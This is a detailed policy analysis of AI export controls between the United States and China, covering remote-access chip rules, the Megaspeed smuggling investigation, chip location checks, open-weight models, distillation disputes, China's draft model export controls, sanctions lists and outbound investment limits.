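On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

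### Eighteen months without a replacement

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act. It would let BIS require licences for using a controlled chip over a network, wherever the chip is. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule in November.

Withdrawing the Diffusion rule also caused confusion about an older control. Since November 2023, companies had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a firm with a Chinese parent, even one in a third country. The Diffusion rule had moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, some exporters wondered whether they could sell to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

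BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that they could not. It confirmed in its guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied to any company whose ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS did not tell genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing the chips they already had.

A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy an H100, but it could rent one from a Malaysian-owned company because the guidance did not restrict remote access.

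### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its official documents refer to AI as "super intelligence", as an executive order requires. These are the main provisions:

- **Remote access.** A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the operator will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS will decide case by case.
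- **Later changes of use.** A data centre operator also needs a licence if it takes on such customers after receiving its chips.
- **Identifying users.** Overseas data centres that serve companies from these countries have to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must check whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers.
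- **Five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
- **Transition.** Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

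An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Kimi K2 in about four months. A Chinese developer can therefore train a fairly large model abroad without a licence, but matching the computation used to train Grok 4 would take the same chips more than 50 years.

According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work over a network. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train one large model but would work well for inference, which does not need thousands of connected chips.

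BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems run on the same chips as language models. To apply the exemption, a data centre operator would have to know what its customer was running on the chips, and the customer could change the program overnight. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, which runs TikTok and also develops AI models.

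The rule applies when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, even if a Chinese company uses them remotely. Lawler's bill would give BIS clearer authority over that use because it covers remote access itself.

Morrison Foerster also call some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centre projects "contestable". These projects gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule. If BIS acts on its view, an operator could be penalised for business that it had good reason to think was legal.

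### Megaspeed

Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Such rentals were generally legal before November 2026, but investigators suspect that some of the chips were shipped to China, which would have been illegal.

Singapore's police and customs service began their investigation in February 2025. They suspected false declarations about servers that several companies had bought and sent through Singapore to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

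Such questions are hard for one country to answer alone. Singapore needed records from Supermicro, the American company that made the servers, and from the places the servers might have reached. Its Ministry of Home Affairs said that Supermicro had provided limited cooperation and that American authorities had given little help despite repeated requests.

The Commerce Department had started its own investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department quoted by ABC News. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American officials and Singaporean police also checked Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

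In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a warning for providing information they believed she knew to be inaccurate. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

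The case became a political crisis in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang raised security concerns. The board reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia said that senior American officials had given their views and that the board was confident his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted him. Nvidia also set up a board committee on export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

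Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but the Commerce Department had not. President Trump described this as a disagreement between officials who wanted to be friendly with China and others who wanted a "blowup". The dispute may explain why BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. BIS is part of the Commerce Department and normally writes its own rules.

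BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List a week later. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by American export law, and BIS will presume that applications should be refused. In the listing, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. BIS had good reason to name each company separately, because its rule extending the list to subsidiaries is suspended until January.

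The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to buy new chips and spare parts, but it does not disable the processors the company already has. As of 1 December, no American charges against Megaspeed were public, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

### How many chips smugglers move

Jensen Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

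Criminal cases give a minimum for the scale of smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months. Singapore charged four companies with fraud in July 2026 over servers sent to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight processors, that case would involve more than 7,000 processors.

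In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia processors had reached China in three months. Dealers were charging about $490,000 for a server with eight B200 chips. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It extrapolated from known cases and press reports. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of the smuggling goes undetected.

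If the figure of 140,000 chips is about right, smugglers moved a sixth as many chips in a year as BIS had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026. That would add a lot to Chinese computing power but fall far short of demand. The high prices of banned Blackwell servers in mainland China also suggest that smugglers could not bring in nearly as many as customers wanted.

Counts of smuggled chips also don't include the computing power that Chinese companies rented legally. A single customer renting 10,000 H100s in Malaysia would have had as many chips as the think tank's lowest estimate of the total smuggled into China in 2024.

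### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can visit a data centre, but they cannot easily count tens of thousands of processors or return every week. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips electronically.

In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second, so the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

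Suppose an operator in southern Malaysia registers a chip, and a server in Singapore gets a reply from it after 2 milliseconds. The signal can travel at most 400 kilometres there and back in that time, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. If smugglers moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can also cause delays. A chip that does not reply could be in China, in a warehouse or broken. Smugglers might also extract the secret key and have another machine answer in the chip's place. The checks would therefore be most useful for choosing which data centres to inspect.

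Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers would not choose to install it, so the checks would have to be compulsory to catch them. Bot Mutiny reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, says Nvidia privately told him it could implement chip tracking.

Nvidia has argued against building remote "kill switches" into its chips because hackers could misuse them. Checking a chip's location doesn't require a kill switch, since the chip only has to respond to a message. Foreign customers may still distrust chips that can be located. China's internet regulator cited American proposals to add tracking to chips when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025.

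Location checks would not prevent remote access, because a chip in Malaysia would pass them even while a company in Beijing was using it.

### What host countries will enforce

The November rule depends heavily on data centre operators in countries whose own laws do not forbid renting chips to Chinese companies. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". Singapore does expect companies to take such controls into account, and it prosecutes those that lie to Singaporean officials or suppliers.

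Malaysia goes somewhat further. Since July 2025 companies have needed a Malaysian permit to send powerful American AI chips out of the country or through it (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Importing them requires no permit. Renting chips to a foreign customer does not count as re-exporting them, so Malaysian law has the same gap that American law had. Malaysia's trade ministry inspects data centres, but it said its visits to Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate had not cleared the company of wrongdoing.

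BIS can put pressure on host governments as well as operators, because its rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Malaysia and Singapore trade heavily with both the United States and China and have little to gain from taking sides.

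Host countries also have reason to complain about the exemption for American companies. A Malaysian operator now needs a licence for every shipment of advanced chips, while Microsoft can bring the same chips into Malaysia without one. BIS can argue that it has more control over a company with an American parent, but the rule also helps American cloud companies win business from local ones. Because the US government is also promoting exports of American AI systems, host countries may suspect that the exemption is partly intended to give American companies this advantage.

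A blanket refusal to let Chinese companies rent chips would also hurt the United States by reducing its leverage over them. The US government cannot take back an H200 once it has been sold, but a data centre operator can cut off a tenant within minutes, so a Chinese developer that rents computing power is easier to pressure than one that owns its chips. BIS could keep that leverage by licensing some rentals and monitoring how customers use them. If it refuses nearly all of them after February, Chinese developers will have more reason to buy from Huawei or smugglers, over whom BIS has much less control.

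## Open-weight models, distillation and control over models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, also called weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Nobody can cut off a user who has already downloaded the model, whereas tenants of a data centre can lose their access. Several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the strongest of them was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, which are American.

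### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model's weights are ordinary computer files. Moonshot posted the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on the website Hugging Face on 4 November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

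Moonshot could remove the files from Hugging Face, but it could not delete copies that others had already downloaded. It would not know who was running them, because the model works without contacting its maker. If further releases were banned, existing users could keep running the model, though it would slowly go out of date. Design software also goes out of date after a cut-off, but users can run it only until their licences expire.

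Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious one. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could barely hold the compressed K3.1 Pro, and in practice a company would need two servers with eight H200s each. A government that controls processors can limit how widely a rival uses an open model, even though it cannot take the model away.

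Developers also have to deal with a model's dangerous abilities before they publish its weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter out requests for help with hacking, but anyone who has the weights can remove such filters.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter or sell it. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did. Within a week DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers by the end of the month.

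Few Western banks or hospitals would send confidential data to a server in China, but they can run an open-weight Chinese model on their own servers or pay an American cloud company to run it. Publishing its models' weights let DeepSeek reach users it could not have reached by selling a service. Outside developers also improve open models without pay, for example by adapting them to Huawei's chips.

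Publishing a model's weights also helps a company that lacks processors, because other companies can run the model. In February 2025 DeepSeek's servers could not keep up with demand, so it stopped selling credit for its application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Microsoft could meet some of that demand with Nvidia chips that DeepSeek was not allowed to buy.

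But DeepSeek earned nothing from R1's users at Microsoft. Any cloud company can offer an open model and charge less than its maker, which still has to pay for training. Moonshot compromised by selling access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. It charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

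Alibaba has been less open. It released an open version of its Qwen3.8-Max model, but in mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba said the new model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The company runs China's largest cloud business, so it needs other companies' servers less than DeepSeek did. A company whose model is nearly the best available can charge for it, so it gives up more revenue by publishing the weights.

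The Interconnects newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If other Chinese companies catch up with the leaders, they may well follow Alibaba's example.

### Downloads and use

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, more than any other country's, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The same month, an official at China's industry ministry said that total downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion, as 人民網日本語版's *中国、AIオープンソースLLMの世界累計ダウンロード数が100億回を突破* (2026) reported.

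That is more than one download for every person on Earth, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly. A student's experiment with a small model also counts as much as a bank's installation of a large one.

A few open models get most of the use, a pattern Interconnects describes as "brutally concentrated". According to Interconnects, the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models make existing tasks much cheaper. It predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive work, such as automating a company's back office.

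### How far behind open models are

Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a closed model with an equal or better score was on sale to the public. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
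| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. It scored 337, compared with 323 for Ergo and 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model.

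Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the secret ones are probably more reliable.

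K3.1 Pro also does less well in everyday use than on benchmarks. It came 13th among all models on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they perform real tasks for users. 问舟 reports that the ranking drew on more than 17,500 sessions. All these comparisons leave out models that American companies use internally but have not released.

### How distillation works

American companies can also withhold their AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell theirs in China. Distillation is a way around this. A developer sends a "teacher" model many questions, collects its answers and trains a "student" model to reproduce them.

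A student model can learn more from a teacher model's answer than from trial and error. If the student attempts a geometry problem by itself, the only feedback it gets may be whether its final result was right, whereas training on a teacher's 2,000-token solution can correct its prediction of every token.

In its paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained one copy by trial and error and another on about 800,000 examples produced by its own models. The copy trained on the examples solved 73% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for the other.

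Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission, which American developers forbid in their terms of service. To make this harder, they block suspicious accounts and hide most of the reasoning a model produces before its answer, since that reasoning is especially useful for training a student model.

### The accusations and the replies

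In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025. The pressure grew in the autumn of 2026, when three American security agencies took up the issue, Anthropic complained again and OpenAI published its first report on its measures against distillation, according to DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

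In September 2025, before Anthropic's accusation, DeepSeek answered OpenAI in material accompanying its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that some web pages it used contained text generated by OpenAI's models. In October 2026, MOFCOM rejected American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets and credited Chinese progress to "long-term commitment to basic research", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

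Anthropic can count requests to its servers but cannot see what customers did with the answers. The count still gives some idea of what distillation could have achieved. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. A model gets its general knowledge from training on trillions of tokens, so the Chinese companies could not have copied that knowledge from Claude.

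Later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason, write software and use tools, need far less data. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are 16 times the number of examples that transformed the Qwen model, while DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are less than a fifth of that number. If Anthropic's figures are right, distillation could have helped MiniMax a great deal but DeepSeek only in narrower areas.

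The timing of new models is weaker evidence. DoNews notes that Chinese companies released little of importance for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences, and that critics took this as proof that the companies depended on distillation. Willison reported that K3.1 Pro then scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53.

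Moonshot might have collected answers before the defences improved, or through accounts that Anthropic missed. But a model that outscores most of its possible teachers has probably learned some of its skills in other ways. 问舟 reports that Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro from K3 by large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in hundreds of fields.

Distillation therefore probably saves Chinese companies some months and a lot of computing power, but it does not explain most of what their models can do. Blocking it completely would slow them down but not stop them. CNBC cited Tao as saying that limits on both distillation and Nvidia chips could widen the gap between the leading Chinese and American models through 2027.

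### The order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States.

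Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the order as an "unprecedented" use of export controls.

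The government could withdraw these models because they ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled. Cody argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had reached its index score by 9 June, and the higher-scoring K3.1 Pro was free to download 148 days later. A lasting ban might therefore have kept Fable 5's level of ability scarce for about that long. The index measures general ability, so the gap may have been longer for whatever skills worried the government.

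The government has since kept some control over new American models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give officials access to models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework by October, so it was unclear which models were covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

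Controls on published weights could also conflict with the US constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include safeguards in case they do.

The American government cannot stop Chinese companies from publishing models, but in October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using those companies' AI products and services. MOFCOM called the order discriminatory and an abuse of the idea of national security. The order deprives Chinese companies of some customers, but private American companies can still run Kimi or DeepSeek.

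### China's draft controls

China was also preparing to restrict access to its own models. In June 2026 its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) began talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In July, Trivium China described the US and Chinese governments as squeezing Chinese models "from opposite ends of the pipeline".

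The draft of 16 October was fairly mild. It would add 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The clusters category includes designs for AI processors and fast connections between them.

The draft would restrict any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion rule used the same 10²⁶ threshold for closed models. The draft would also restrict models trained on data that China classifies as "important" and ban exports of those trained on "core" data, a category tied to national security.

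K3.1 Pro is well over the limit on parameters. It uses about 104 billion parameters per token. At six operations per parameter for each token, it would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the limit on operations, ten times as many as Kimi K2 was trained on. But Moonshot has already published K3.1 Pro, and the draft exempts public technology.

*跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026) explains how this exemption divides the leading Chinese models. Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Kimi K3 is exempt, while ERNIE 5.0 is subject to the controls because it is closed. Qwen4-Max, a closed model from a leading developer, would probably be subject to them too.

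A MOFCOM spokesperson told Xinhua how the rules would treat the different ways of supplying a restricted model abroad:

| How the company supplies the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | No licence |
| By publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
| On its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On other servers abroad | Export licence |

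China's controls are strictest when a foreign customer gets a private copy of a closed model. A company that sells access from a server can stop the service, so allowing this doesn't reduce China's leverage. Publishing the weights gives up that leverage, but China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) says it wants to encourage open-source development.

The draft is not yet law, but companies already have to register some exports. Since 16 October, MOFCOM's Notice No. 48 (2026) has required them to tell the ministry before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. The last case resembles Meta's attempt to buy the AI company Manus, which China blocked in April. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models and licensing them abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the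 state broadcaster CCTV.

Automatic licences would let the ministry become stricter later without a new law, by reviewing the applications properly. China could then hold back its best future models, though it would have no control over those already released.

### Whether users become dependent

Users of an open model depend on its maker much less than buyers of chips or magnets depend on their suppliers. The maker cannot switch the model off, and if users run it on their own servers, the maker cannot see how they use it. Farrell and Newman describe two kinds of power, watching a network and shutting others out of it, and both require a hub that traffic must pass through.

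Switching models is also easy. Moonshot's API accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so Willison could test K3.1 Pro with a tool that works with any service using that format. A company with programs built on Kimi might only have to change a web address and a model name, then check that the results are still good enough. Switching takes longer if the company has trained Kimi further on its own data, but still far less time than moving custom software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's chips.

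Users can even remove features they dislike. DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version that it had retrained to discuss them. Hidden faults are a more serious risk, because a user can inspect every parameter of a model and still not know what it will do in an unusual situation.

Users do depend on the supply of new models. If China stopped all releases, a company that wanted open weights could switch to Amazon's Ergo, which is about three months behind K3.1 Pro according to Raschka's figures. For most business uses, that would be a small loss.

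It could become a larger one if free Chinese models left competitors with no reason to publish their own. Low Chinese prices drove rare-earth refineries outside China out of business, and it took years to start replacing them. Amazon's decision to publish Ergo suggests that competitors still have a reason to publish models. A company with a large cloud business can earn money from an open model by renting out the servers that run it.

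## Sanctions lists, investment limits and merger reviews

Chinese developers that release their models for free need investors to fund new ones. Governments can restrict that investment, and the United States can also cut a company off from dollar payments. China has no comparable power over payments, but its regulators can delay mergers between foreign companies and stop Chinese start-ups from selling themselves to foreign buyers. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus.

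### Dollar payments and the three American lists

Suppose Huawei owes a Malaysian supplier $10 million. Huawei's bank and the supplier's bank each keep a dollar account with the same New York bank, which moves the money from one account to the other. The New York bank has to obey American law, even though neither company is American.

The US Treasury uses this power through its list of Specially Designated Nationals. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. If Huawei were on it, the New York bank would have to freeze the $10 million and report it to the Treasury. Most foreign banks would stop serving Huawei too, because they would otherwise risk losing their own accounts in New York, which they need to do business in dollars.

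The other two lists are much less restrictive. The Entity List restricts exports. The Pentagon lists companies that it considers part of China's military industry. Since 30 June 2026 it has been barred from signing contracts with them, and from June 2027 it will also be barred from buying their products through other suppliers.

| | Treasury blocking list | BIS Entity List | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|---|
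| Main restriction | Nearly all dealings with Americans | Exports under American jurisdiction | Defense Department purchases |
| Dollar payments | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| American investment | Prohibited | Allowed by this list | Allowed by this list |
| Subsidiaries | Covered if at least half owned | Covered only if BIS names them, while the affiliates rule is suspended | Covered if a listed company controls them |

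Tencent's shares fell by about 7% the day after the Pentagon listed the company in January 2025. The Pentagon's list does not restrict exports, so BIS could still approve advanced chips for Tencent in 2026.

### Why the Treasury rarely blocks large technology companies

The Treasury has blocked many smaller Chinese companies, such as the Beijing cybersecurity firm Integrity Technology Group in January 2025. In 2021, it instead put Huawei, SMIC and the AI company SenseTime on a weaker list that only bars Americans from buying their publicly traded shares and bonds. SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong when the Treasury listed it that December. The company postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, with help from Chinese state funds.

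Blocking a large company also hurts its customers. In April 2018 the Treasury blocked Rusal, a Russian company and one of the world's largest aluminium producers, and the price of aluminium rose by about 30% within two weeks. The Treasury repeatedly gave customers more time to end their dealings with Rusal, and lifted the sanctions the following January, after the company's main owner reduced his stake. Blocking SMIC could similarly hurt manufacturers that use its older chips.

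Full sanctions would also affect companies in the United States, because they automatically cover any company at least half owned by blocked ones. Tencent owns all of Riot Games, the Los Angeles company behind *League of Legends*, so blocking Tencent would make it illegal for Americans to buy anything in the game without a Treasury licence.

China could respond by no longer approving rare-earth exports, and its companies would have a strong reason to move payments out of dollars. China's system for international payments in yuan, CIPS, handled 175 trillion yuan (about $24 trillion) in 2024. The main private clearing system for dollars, CHIPS, handles that much in about two weeks, so CIPS is not yet a substitute. But blocking a company as large as Tencent would help CIPS grow, which is the risk Clayton and colleagues cite in arguing for restraint. Export controls already deny Huawei most of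 the technology that the United States wants to keep from it, without that risk.

### The affiliates rule

The Entity List traditionally did not cover subsidiaries that were legally separate from their listed parents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to find and list each one, and the parent could then set up another. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) adopted the Treasury's 50% test, which automatically covers companies at least half owned by listed entities. The rule took effect on 29 September 2025.

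BIS gives an example in which two listed companies, A and B, own 35% and 15% of company C. Together they own 50%, so C falls under the restrictions. If A and B face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply to C. Company D, which is half owned by C, is covered too, although A and B's combined share of D is only 25%. If D owned half of another company, the rule would also cover that company, in which A and B's combined share would be 12.5%.

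A small sale of shares can end this automatic coverage. If B reduced its stake in C from 15% to 14%, the total would fall to 49%, and neither C nor D would automatically be covered. BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign, and it can still list such a company by name. It also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50%.

Exporters have to work out who owns their customers, and BIS can penalise them for a mistake even if they acted in good faith. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it has to resolve the question or apply for a licence before shipping.

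WireScreen (2025), a company that sells data on Chinese firms, counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule covered, compared with about 1,300 Chinese parties already on the list. The total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration. Only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. Sayari, another data company, estimated in *BIS50* (2025) that the rule added tens of thousands of entities worldwide. Both companies sell the ownership checks that the rule makes necessary, so they benefit from high estimates.

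BIS expected only about 170 extra licence applications a year from the main part of the rule. Many of the affected companies probably buy little American technology. Others would lose their suppliers, since few exporters apply for a licence that BIS is likely to refuse.

The rule was in force for six weeks. The United States agreed to suspend it as part of the trade truce with China, for one year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, when China's suspension of its broadest rare-earth controls also runs out. Listed companies have therefore had more than a year's warning in which to reduce their stakes to 49%.

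### American limits on investment

Until recently, Americans could freely invest in Chinese companies that they were not allowed to supply with chips. Georgetown's CSET found that American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money invested in such companies, though some of it came from other investors.

A Treasury rule in force since 2 January 2025 prohibits some investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and requires Americans to report others. It bans investment in companies that develop chip-design software, make advanced processors or build the machines for producing them. For AI, the restrictions depend mainly on how much computation a company has used to train a model. Americans must report an investment if the total exceeds 10²³ operations and may not invest if it exceeds 10²⁵.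 Lower limits apply to some models trained on biological data. The rule also bans investment in AI meant only for military or mass-surveillance use.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so based on that model alone, an American fund could have invested in Moonshot if it notified the Treasury. Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach the upper limit for permitted investment after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used barely less than that for the much smaller K2, so the newer model has very probably barred American funds from investing in the company.

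The Treasury said it was concerned more about the help that investors give companies than about their money. American venture capitalists help start-ups hire managers, find customers and attract other investors. The rule therefore exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, which give a buyer little influence over the company.

In December 2025 Congress put the limits into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act adds hypersonic systems, makes supercomputing a separate category and extends the limits to other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Treasury has until March 2027 to write new regulations. Only Congress can repeal the act, whereas any president could have withdrawn the executive order behind the original rule.

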